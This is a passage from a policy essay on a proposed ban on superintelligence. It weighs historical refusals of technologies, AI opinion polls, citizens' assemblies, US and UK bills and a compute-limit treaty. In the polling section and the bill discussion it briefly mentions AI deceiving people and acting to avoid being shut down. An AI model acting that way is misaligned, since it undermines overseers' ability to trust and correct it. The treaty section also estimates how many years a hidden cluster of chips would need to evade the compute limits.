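The ordinance was later good for business. When the biotechnology company Biogen was looking for an American site in 1980, it chose Cambridge despite the rules, partly because, as an executive put it, "the battle has been fought" there, while neighboring towns were unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried nearby Somerville, which had no rules. Two hundred residents came to a meeting, the city refused a permit, and the company eventually moved to Cambridge. Scheffler counts ninety communities with their own rules by 2024 in the region, which now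 has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology research. The ordinance deserves only part of the credit, because Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway.

Public attention did not last. By 1979 the city's oversight committee had lost too many members to function. The council had also accidentally repealed the 1977 rules in 1978, a mistake that came to light when Biogen applied for permission. The company helped the city write a new ordinance but resisted a full annual review, because it did not want to spend millions of dollars on a plant that the city might shut. An AI developer would object to expiring approvals for the same reason.

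### Austria votes on a finished power plant

On 5 November 1978, Austrians voted on whether to open the country's first nuclear power plant, which had been built at Zwentendorf on the Danube but had never produced electricity. About 50.5% voted against opening it. The margin was roughly 30,000 out of 3.2 million valid votes, so the result would have been reversed if about 15,000 people had switched sides.

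Many voters were also judging the government. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, a Social Democrat who supported the plant, had hinted that he might resign if he lost. That gave conservatives who had no objection to nuclear power a reason to vote against the plant. Kreisky stayed in office and won a larger majority six months later, which suggests that he was more popular than the plant. The result doesn't show how many voters had weighed the reactor's risks.

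Even so, the refusal lasted. Austria's parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978, and an attempt to reverse the ban failed in 1985, a year before the Chernobyl disaster. In 1999 Austria added the ban to its constitution. The narrow majority of 1978 had grown into a near-consensus, partly because of accidents in other countries that those voters could not have foreseen.

The vote came after the country had spent billions of schillings on the plant, and utilities later built a coal-fired station nearby. A rough calculation gives a sense of the possible harm. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson (2007), in the Lancet article *Electricity generation and health*, estimated that air pollution from coal kills about 25 people in Europe for each terawatt-hour of electricity. Running 80% of the time, the 692-megawatt reactor would have produced

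0.692 × 8,760 × 0.8 ≈ 4,850 gigawatt-hours,

or nearly 5 terawatt-hours a year. Replacing all of that with typical European coal power would have cost about 120 lives a year. The true figure is certainly lower, because the new station had good filters and Austria gets most of its electricity from rivers. Austrians also import electricity, some of it from Czech reactors near the border, so they did not entirely avoid the risk that they voted against.

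### Germany closes its reactors

Germany's decision to give up nuclear power provides better evidence about what a country loses by refusing a technology. Germans never held a referendum on it, but large majorities opposed nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in March 2011, and Angela Merkel's government responded within days by shutting the oldest reactors. An ethics commission that included church leaders and social scientists recommended a complete exit within a decade, and in June parliament approved one by 513 votes to 79. The same government had extended the reactors' lives only months earlier, and nothing had happened to the German reactors in between.

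Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha examined the result in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022). They trained a statistical model on hourly power plant data to predict how much each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had kept running. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. In the 2019 version, they estimated the cost at about $12 billion a year, mostly from roughly 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. In the published version, they estimated €3–8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths.

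In return, Germany got a lower risk of nuclear accidents. The Japanese government has estimated the cost of Fukushima at 21.5 trillion yen, or roughly €175 billion. If a German accident would cost the same, the lower risk justified spending €3–8 billion a year only if the ten closed reactors would otherwise have had an accident every 22 to 58 years. By 2011 the world's reactors had operated for a combined total of about 14,500 years and had two accidents on that scale, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one about every 725 years. An accident might do more damage in crowded Germany, but it would have to cost 12 to 33 times as much as Fukushima to justify the closures.

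Defenders of the phase-out dispute the comparison. Jarvis and his colleagues assumed that Germany would have built as much wind and solar if it had kept its reactors. The energy economist Claudia Kemfert and others argue that nuclear plants get in the way of renewable energy, and the promise to close them was part of the political bargain that paid for wind and solar subsidies. If so, the phase-out should get credit for some of the coal that Germany has since stopped burning. The estimate of deaths also depends on how harmful fine particles are at low concentrations. These objections could considerably reduce the estimated harm, but they would not easily eliminate it, since Germany could have closed its coal plants first.

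The public later had second thoughts. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had driven up energy prices by the time the last three reactors closed in April 2023, and 59% of Germans in a poll for the broadcaster ARD called the decision wrong. By then, operators had let staff go and begun dismantling the older plants, so reversing the policy would have taken years.

### The delay of Golden Rice

Golden Rice is a harder case, because people disagree about whether the public refused it. In 2000 Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced that they had modified rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice, which they considered an untested risk and a distraction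 from better diets. In 2013 protesters tore up a trial field in the Philippines.

In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated what India lost by delaying Golden Rice, assuming that it could have introduced the crop in 2002. They calculated that the delay would have been rational only if Indian officials believed the rice would cause harm worth at least $199 million a year. Over a decade, by their calculation, India lost about 1.4 million years of healthy life because of the delay.

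The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that Golden Rice was delayed mainly because it was not ready, rather than because of activists. The original version contained very little beta-carotene, and scientists did not publish a much richer one until 2005. In 2014 the International Rice Research Institute, which was developing the crop, reported that its leading version yielded less than the local rice farmers already grew. Meanwhile, vitamin supplements had sharply reduced vitamin A deficiency among Filipino children. If Stone and Glover are right, India could not have had a useful crop in 2002, and Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is much too high.

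Potrykus blames regulation for the delay. Breeders normally try many plants in the field and keep the best, but rules for genetically modified crops made each trial slow and expensive. Public fears could therefore have delayed the rice through these rules, even without protests. His explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how many years of the delay the rules caused.

In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for commercial planting. Farmers' groups and Greenpeace sued, and in 2024 an appeals court revoked the permit because there was no full scientific certainty that the rice was safe. Regulators in several countries had found it safe to eat, but the plaintiffs needed to show only that some doubt remained. An opponent of AI might use a requirement for scientific consensus in a similar way.

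### How the decisions compare

| Case | Who decided | How informed they were | Could they reverse it? | Did it hold elsewhere? | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germline editing, from 2015 | Scientists; legislatures made the binding laws | Scientists well, most of the public little | Yes, and scientists dropped the consensus condition | Partly; He Jiankui ignored it | Caution looks right, and nobody has tested the condition |
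| Asilomar, 1975 | Scientists | Well, on the biology | Yes; the NIH later relaxed its rules | Mostly | Successful, but narrow |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | City council, advised by residents | Well, after about 100 hours | Yes | No; scientists could work in other cities | Some delay, and lasting trust |
| Zwentendorf, 1978 | Voters | Unevenly, and party politics interfered | In law, but not in practice | No; neighbors kept their reactors | Popular in Austria, with some cost |
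| Mitochondrial donation, 2015 | Parliament, after consultation | Well | Yes, except for children already born | No; countries differ | Promising, with few births so far |
| German phase-out, 2011 | Elected government, under public pressure | Hastily | Hardly, once dismantling began | No; France kept its reactors | Probably harmful |
| Golden Rice, from 2000 | Regulators and courts, under pressure from campaigners | Regulators well, the public poorly | Yes, but not the deaths | No; countries differ | Probably harmful, though the amount is disputed |

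In Cambridge and in Britain, people considered a specific proposal and could approve it with conditions. In Austria, voters could only accept or reject a whole industry, and in Germany the government acted while the Fukushima accident was still in the news. The subjects were no easier in Cambridge and Britain, where the process went well. Recombinant DNA was at least as unfamiliar to a Cambridge nurse as a nuclear reactor was to an Austrian voter.

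Nobody could identify the victims of the refusals that probably did harm. A German who dies of heart disease doesn't know that a coal plant contributed to it, and the parents of a child who goes blind in a village in Bihar have probably never heard of Golden Rice. Patients with mitochondrial disease, by contrast, could go to Parliament and explain what they wanted. People whom a superintelligence might cure are somewhere in between, because they know they are ill but can't know whether it would have arrived in time to help them.

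Most of these decisions applied in only one place, which was usually tolerable because one place's choice posed little danger to others. Harvard's biologists could take their experiments to another city without endangering Cambridge very much, and a British child with donated mitochondria poses no danger to anyone in France. Germline editing is more like AI because edited genes can spread across borders, though only over generations. That gave governments time to respond to He Jiankui's experiment, but they might have no such time if one country allowed a dangerous superintelligence.

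The record also probably understates the value of refusing a technology, because people can see the failures of technologies they approved but not the failures they avoided by refusing. Austrians will never know whether the Zwentendorf reactor would have run safely for forty years or had an accident in its third year. We can roughly count the deaths from coal burned in place of a reactor, but we can't count any lives saved by keeping a reactor closed.

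## What does the public want, and how could its consent be established?

Austrians voted on one power plant, and Cambridge's council decided about a few laboratories, but nobody has held a vote on superintelligence. Most of the evidence about public support therefore comes from opinion polls, most of them American.

The Future of Life Institute published a survey alongside its statement. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, polled 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought nobody should ever build superhuman AI or that its builders should wait until it is "proven safe and controllable". Only 5% wanted companies to develop it "as quickly as possible".

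The 64% combines the 30% of respondents who said never with about 34% who would allow superhuman AI once someone had shown it to be safe. It is less clear what the second group would accept as evidence of safety. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the cautious option is to develop the technology "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe". The institute's article at one point changes this to "scientific agreement", which is closer to the statement's first condition. Someone who would accept a government inspector's approval might choose the pollsters' version and reject the institute's.

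Hardin quotes Max Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But the 95% includes two groups that asked for neither a race nor a ban: about 11% who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes, and 16% whom the pollsters classed as ambiguous.

### What the respondents knew

The respondents first read a short description of superhuman AI. It said that many researchers think such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. Even with this summary of both sides, respondents who had never thought about the subject were giving a first reaction.

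Most respondents saw good reasons both to develop superhuman AI and not to. Of those polled, 67% considered solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop it, and 59% said the same about competing with other countries. Since 64% wanted to wait for proof of safety or never build it, at least 23% must have held that view while also considering competition a good reason to build it (59 + 64 − 100). The pollsters did not make respondents choose between falling behind a rival and accepting a higher risk.

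Sixty-six percent of respondents called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason *not* to develop superhuman AI, while 23% called it a bad reason. Some of the latter may have thought extinction too unlikely to matter, and others were probably confused by the double negative.

Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about current AI with 16 questions. Only 24% got 12 or more right, and 15% got seven or fewer. Among the high scorers, 79% said extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low scorers. This suggests that people become more cautious as they learn more, but the choice of questions partly explains the gap. Two of the answers the test counted as correct were that AI can already deceive people and that it can act to avoid being shut down, and people who know those things have more reason to worry.

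People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge leaned the other way. Of them, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of people who work in AI. But respondents could endorse as many approaches as they liked, and even more AI workers supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. It is therefore risky to quote any one of these percentages alone.

The survey also asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first, national regulators second, and technology companies fourth. About half the respondents chose some kind of scientific organization, which means many Americans who distrust the companies would leave the decision to experts rather than keep it for themselves.

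### How the question changes the answer

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. All five found majorities for caution, but these ranged from 55% to 77%.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | What people could say | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The *use* of AI is moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 59% too quickly |
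| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should stop or slow down *powerful* AI *until their safety can be evaluated*, keep the current pace or move faster | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |
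| Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 71% too quickly |

CBS and Quinnipiac asked almost the same question within about a week of each other. Quinnipiac's version specified powerful systems and gave a reason for stopping, and the share who wanted companies to stop was two and a half times as large. The polls also reached people differently, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Still, a campaigner could truthfully report that 77% of Americans want companies to stop or slow down, while an industry lobbyist could truthfully report that only 12% want them to stop.

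Opinion also differs by party. In the CBS poll, 68% of Democrats but 41% of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. In the other three polls with results by party, majorities of both parties thought AI was moving too fast.

None of the five polls included a question about superintelligence or about what people would give up for a slower pace. Gallup came closer to the second in the spring of 2025, when it asked Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. But "more slowly" is abstract, and a cancer patient might answer differently if the question mentioned a delayed treatment.

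American opinion does not seem typical of the rest of the world, though a commenter on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), a forum post that shared the letter, guessed that it is. British opinion may be similar, since a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025 found 60% in favor of outlawing AI smarter than humans. But when the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries that year how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life, half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea.

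Despite their faults, these polls show that strong public buy-in does not exist in the United States. Even if a third of the 64% changed their minds after thinking hard about the cures they might miss, about 43% of the public would still object to building superhuman AI under present conditions. Showing that people have consented would take much better evidence, because a favorable majority might also disappear once people understood the danger.

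### What Americans voted on in November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was a new issue. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat the sitting governor after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centers. But *The AI backlash needs a plan* (Newton, 2026) reports that voters in exit polls were angriest about prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not seem to decide people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures.

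How much AI seemed to matter to voters also depended on the question. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centers as the most important one for their vote. In an exit poll, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, which is easy for a voter to say once a pollster has mentioned them. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that even more people said the same about several other issues.

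The local ballot measures are better evidence, because voters were deciding about something specific. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counts 41 measures on data centers in ten states, 40 of which went against the industry. These votes show that communities will refuse AI projects when they get the chance. They don't show that voters were rejecting superintelligence, because people living near a planned data center have other reasons to oppose it, such as electricity bills. A local vote also doesn't stop a company from training the same model in another state.

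AI-focused political committees spent $72.3 million, of which Gage attributes $27.9 million to opponents of strict regulation and $44.4 million to its supporters. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) write in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that Democrats won in huge numbers "but with little consensus" on what to do. The election therefore gave the new Congress the authority to decide about AI, as any election would, but no mandate for a particular decision. Congress could still give or withhold consent on the public's behalf, as Britain's Parliament did for mitochondrial donation.

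### How a citizens' assembly works

Polls provide "only broad indicators" of how people judge a proposal, according to *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026). Organizers of a citizens' assembly try to find out what people would think if they had time to study the subject. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*.

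The organizers of a citizens' assembly invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they select members by a second lottery, weighted to match the population in age, sex, education and region. They usually pay the members, since otherwise only people with time and money to spare could come. Experts and campaigners then present evidence and answer questions. Members discuss the evidence in small groups, with a facilitator who stops the most confident from doing all the talking. They then draft recommendations, vote on them and send them to whoever commissioned the assembly. France's Citizens' Convention for Climate brought 150 people together for seven weekends in 2019 and 2020, and they produced 149 proposals.

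The political scientist James Fishkin invented the *deliberative poll*, in which participants fill in the same questionnaire before and after the discussion rather than writing recommendations. Researchers can then measure how far opinions moved.

Taiwan has used this method for AI. The Loop's *Rethinking global governance with AI and deliberation* describes forums there in which software from Stanford moderated discussions among hundreds of people. In March 2024 the digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 of the volunteers to mirror the population. They met online in small groups to discuss deepfakes and other internet deception. That summer parliament passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for their advertisements. The problem was narrow, and few people except scammers had a reason to oppose the solution.

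AI companies have run the largest public consultations. Noema describes a 2022 Meta forum in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality, and two later forums on chatbots with more than 1,000 people each. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries within a week. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, about a thousand Americans wrote principles for a chatbot, and the resulting model was less biased in some areas than the standard one. These consultations covered how people use AI and how it should behave, not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

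### How far opinions move

Deliberation can greatly change people's minds about a technology, as it did with nuclear power in South Korea. In 2017 the government of the new president, Moon Jae-in, stopped work on two half-finished reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, which he had promised to cancel. It let 471 randomly chosen citizens decide whether to resume construction. They studied material from both sides for about a month and then met for three days. As the undecided made up their minds, support for finishing the reactors rose from 37% to 60%, and opposition rose from 28% to 40%. The government finished the reactors. The same citizens also recommended, by a small majority, that the country rely less on nuclear power in future, so the industry had not simply won them over.

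Deliberation can also change what people are willing to pay. In deliberative polls that Texas electricity companies held in the late 1990s, the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%.

Shifts of 23 and 32 points could reverse the result of many AI polls, but nobody can predict which way opinion would move. The Korean citizens could learn from decades of experience with reactors, whereas people deliberating about superintelligence would hear experts disagree about a machine that does not exist. That might make them more cautious, or they might be impressed by the possible cures.

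### Landemore's plan for a global consultation

Hélène Landemore has argued for years that randomly chosen citizens should help govern AI. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) cites Swiss open-air assemblies, New England town meetings and Indian village councils as precedents. In August 2026, Landemore proposed a faster plan in Noema because she thinks there may not be time to organize assemblies everywhere first.

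Chatbots would first ask people around the world what they want AI to do, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people a month. Within months, AI models would combine the answers into a draft "constitution" and report results separately for each region so that real disagreements stay visible. People would then discuss and correct the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators. If time allowed, local and national assemblies, and referendums where possible, would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could replace the earlier text.

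Landemore acknowledges the weaknesses. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 AI models with surveys of people in 88 countries. Some of the models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any country surveyed. A summary written by such models could replace the world's opinions with those of a small part of it. She suggests having several models debate to preserve a record of their disagreements, but admits that a few companies would still control all of them.

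If AI companies consulted the public through their chatbots, they would also miss many of the people most likely to refuse. In the 2025 survey, 64% of American adults opposed building superhuman AI under present conditions, and 27% of those opponents had never used AI tools. That is about one American adult in six (0.27 × 0.64 ≈ 17%).

Landemore doesn't expect courts to enforce the result. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained influence over decades although many governments violate it. A country that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to chips. This approach could work for rules about how AI treats people, but it is poorly suited to a decision to launch a superintelligence, because a company could decide to launch one long before any such norm had taken hold.

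### An assembly as a witness

A month later, Landemore and Tang proposed a different role for a global assembly. They describe a race among companies within a larger race between the United States and China. The larger race gives the companies their best excuse for racing, and ending it would remove that excuse. Landemore and Tang think both races are stag hunts, in which cooperation is best for everyone but risky without trust, so they look for a source of trust.

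They say it would take verification and "a witness that is credible to all parties". Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have, which could help with verification. But the companies engage these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government has little reason to believe them. Landemore and Tang think an independent global assembly could be the witness.

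Randomly chosen citizens can't inspect a data center, however, so the assembly would have to rely on technical inspectors and judge whether they were honest. Its independence would also be hard to protect. A Chinese member who accused Beijing of cheating might be punished after returning home, and an American who accused Washington might be harassed online. Secret ballots would help protect members, but a government that suspected the assembly of bias would ignore it, as governments ignore United Nations reports now. The idea is most promising as an addition to inspections that governments have already agreed to, because citizens with no career or company to protect have less reason than officials to keep quiet about a violation.

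### Which questions to ask

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* separates deciding what a society values, and how much risk it will bear, from diagnosing a technical incident. An assembly can do the first well, because it needs judgment about values and can take months. It can't diagnose incidents, because that has to be done quickly and by specialists, and the details may be dangerous to share with a large group.

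An assembly could set a limit on *p*, the chance of catastrophe in the threshold formula, and leave experts to estimate its actual value. To set the limit, members would have to compare the gain *G* with the loss *L*, which they can do without knowing how a neural network works. They would still need some technical understanding. If the experts' estimates run from 0.1% to 20%, a limit of 1% can't determine whether to build until someone decides which experts to believe, and whoever chooses them may in effect make the whole decision.

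### Who controls the assembly?

Whoever writes an assembly's question can determine much of its answer. An assembly asked "How should we develop superintelligence safely?" can't easily reply that nobody should, just as the scientists at Asilomar discussed the conditions for their research and not whether to do it. Tech Policy Press's *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 representative citizens who would choose three constitutions for AI. They would first spend three months learning about the technology, far longer than most assemblies allow. But AI experts in government and industry would compile the training materials, and AI companies would supply some of the constitutions. Members could "select" constitutions but not draft them, so they couldn't choose an option that nobody had submitted.

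One remedy is to let each side choose its own witnesses and check the briefing papers for errors, as the Korean organizers did, and to let members call other witnesses. This works best when there are two clear sides. In AI, people who worry about extinction, people who worry about jobs and people who want to build faster would all want their own witnesses, and someone would have to divide the time among them.

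Selecting an assembly's members at random makes them harder to lobby, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. Lobbyists can still try to influence the assembly's witnesses, the press its members read at home, and the politicians who receive its report. Petitions and open consultations lack the protection of random selection. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, found that a group called Build American AI had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to gather a list of more than 500,000 supporters, or about a dollar a name.

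Volunteers can skew the result unintentionally. Suppose half of a population is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to accept an invitation. Then two-thirds of those who accept will be worried, and choosing members by age and region won't correct the imbalance. The organizers of Britain's 2020 climate assembly addressed this by also matching members to the population by their level of concern about climate change.

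When a company runs the consultation, it controls the question, the software and how the answer is used. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* asks whether deliberation commissioned by the organizations it should govern can ever be real oversight, or only "sophisticated forms of legitimacy-seeking". One test is whether the company committed beforehand to accept an answer it would dislike. No launch depended on the outcome of any of the company exercises that Landemore describes.

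Governments break such commitments too. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "without filter", then rejected some and weakened others. In 2021, the convention's members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how well it had taken up their work.

### Can a few hundred people consent for billions?

A random sample can statistically represent a very large population. If 55% of all people would approve a project after deliberating, a randomly chosen assembly of 100 would lack a majority for it about 18% of the time. An assembly of 1,000 would lack one less than 0.1% of the time, whether it represented a city or the whole world. A global assembly therefore needs to be larger than most past ones, but not enormous. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that AI tools could let tens of thousands of people take part while keeping discussion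 in small groups.

But an assembly can represent people without having their permission. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that members of an assembly stop being typical once they have studied the subject. If deliberation changes their minds, they no longer think like the public they were chosen to resemble, and other citizens would have to defer to them blindly. Suppose a global assembly approved a superintelligence while 64% of the public still opposed it. The vote would be good evidence of what the public would think if it were better informed, but it would not amount to public consent, just as one patient's informed consent does not allow a surgeon to operate on a similar patient.

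Ireland got around this problem by following a citizens' assembly with a referendum. In 2017 an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended ending the country's constitutional ban on abortion, and 64% of the members who voted favored allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In the referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters chose to repeal the ban. The assembly had worked out a proposal and shown politicians that ordinary people could accept it, but the public gave its consent only when it voted in the referendum.

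The same combination is hard to imagine for the whole world, because no one could hold a free referendum in every country. Assemblies could also be more useful for rejecting a superintelligence than for approving one. If 1,000 people heard the best case for building it and still voted against it, its builders could no longer say that the public objected out of ignorance. If they voted in favor, the builders would still have to persuade the billions of people who had not taken part.

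## Could the two conditions be made into a working rule?

A survey of scientists or a public vote can't stop anyone from building superintelligence unless a law makes its result binding. Dean Ball, the policy writer who called the 2025 statement counterproductive, doubted that an acceptable law was possible, and several of the statement's defenders argued with him about it online that October.

### Agreeing on the aim first

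Ball objected that the ban would either stop existing research or need a dangerously powerful world authority. According to Mowshowitz, the blogger Scott Alexander answered that people can usefully declare a goal before they have a method, because they can start on specific plans once they know how many others share the goal. Alexander also questioned Ball's picture of how governments would enforce a ban, and asked why even that kind of enforcement would be worse than doing nothing.

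Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, agreed that the statement was not a detailed policy and that much work remained. He was surprised that Ball would not have objected to a flat "never", because he had thought the conditions were a concession to people like Ball.

Max Tegmark gave the example of child labor, arguing that people rightly called for a ban on it before anyone had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about what intelligence is.

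Both men can find support in British history. Parliament barred children under nine from cotton mills in 1819 but appointed no inspectors, and mill owners widely ignored the law. In 1833 it extended the rule to most textile mills and appointed four inspectors. They had no reliable way to check a child's age, since England did not begin civil registration of births until 1837. Doctors certified that a child looked nine, and one dentist urged Parliament to judge age by teeth instead. Legislators could start with a poor definition because they could correct it later. If a developer built superintelligence through a loophole in an early law, there might be nobody left to correct it. Tegmark's example is a good reason to sign the statement, but a legislature would still need the details Ball asked for.

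### What a rule would have to specify

A law based on the two conditions would have to define the banned systems precisely enough for a company to know whether it was building one. It would have to name the people who certify scientific consensus and set the share of them who must agree. Legislators would also need to decide how to measure public buy-in, which countries' publics count, how long an approval lasts, and who can reopen the question.

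Even a standard that sounds exact, such as Peter Vickers's 95% threshold, would leave a lot open if it became law. If 95% of 400 randomly chosen experts agreed, the true share among all experts could easily be anywhere from 93% to 97%, so the law would have to say whether that was enough. Somebody would also have to fix the list of experts before the vote, because just over one in twenty of them could block approval. Otherwise, a company could reduce its critics' share of the list by hiring more researchers, and a foundation that opposed superintelligence could increase it by paying for doctorates.

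The experts would be judging one particular system. Further training can change a model's behavior, so their approval would have to lapse if the developer continued training the system after the vote.

### Two bills in Congress

The two conditions appear word for word in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, introduced in March. But they appear only in the findings, the part of a bill that explains why Congress should act. The binding part would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passed laws on other subjects. Those laws would have to require federal review of AI products before release to make sure they were "safe and effective", give workers a share of the economic gains, and let communities approve or reject data centers that affected them.

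Even then, the moratorium would continue until one of those laws expressly ended it, so it would stay in place if Congress did nothing, much as the statement's ban would if people couldn't agree. But companies could go on training models in the data centers they already had. A town could reject a data center because of its electricity bills, but nobody would get a vote on what was trained inside.

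In September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced the much broader Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, whose full text is now public as Senate bill S. 5493. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The Act would therefore cover AI that is only as good as people at many things, while the 2025 statement covers only systems that far outperform everyone at nearly everything.

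The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had set safety rules. After that, developers would submit plans before starting work and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A board of experts would advise the department, which is a much weaker requirement than scientific consensus. Sanders said in his office's announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future", but the sponsors' summary doesn't provide for a vote by either group.

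Congress can repeal even a permanent law, so the Act would be weaker than the statement in one respect. A later Congress could lift the ban without any scientific consensus, and with no evidence of public support except its own election.

The harshest criticism of the Act is that it would outlaw the leading laboratories' current systems, with prison terms for reckless as well as deliberate violations. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The six listed traits include the capacity to automate AI research and to deceive people. Del Schlangen makes this criticism in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), pointing out that the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research and hack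 into computers.

Schlangen is right about the wording he quotes. The sponsors seem to intend something milder. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and according to the sponsors' summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. But nobody has shown how to remove the ability to deceive from a model that can reason about what people believe. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. When asked how that would work, he referred to the Act, which uses the term once and doesn't define it.

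Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the Act's supporters but describes its passage as unlikely in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but President Trump could still veto the Act. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel has proposed his own ban on superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of the two houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back it, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. Seventy is about one in twenty of Parliament's members.

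### A treaty on computing and research

Scher and colleagues present their draft agreement as an example of how the statement's prohibition could work in practice. Its operative rules limit the computation used to train a model and do not define superintelligence. Anyone could train a model with up to 10²² arithmetic operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the agreement would prohibit training another model on that scale, although people could keep using existing models.

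Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training keeps the chips half busy, 16 of them manage

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations a year,

so a cheat would need about four years to reach 10²⁴. But better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After three more years of such progress, the same result would take a twenty-seventh of the work, and the 16 chips could finish it in about two months.

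For that reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances AI toward superintelligence, though they call such a ban "normally a bad idea". They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They hope to keep the restriction narrow and to exempt uses such as self-driving cars.

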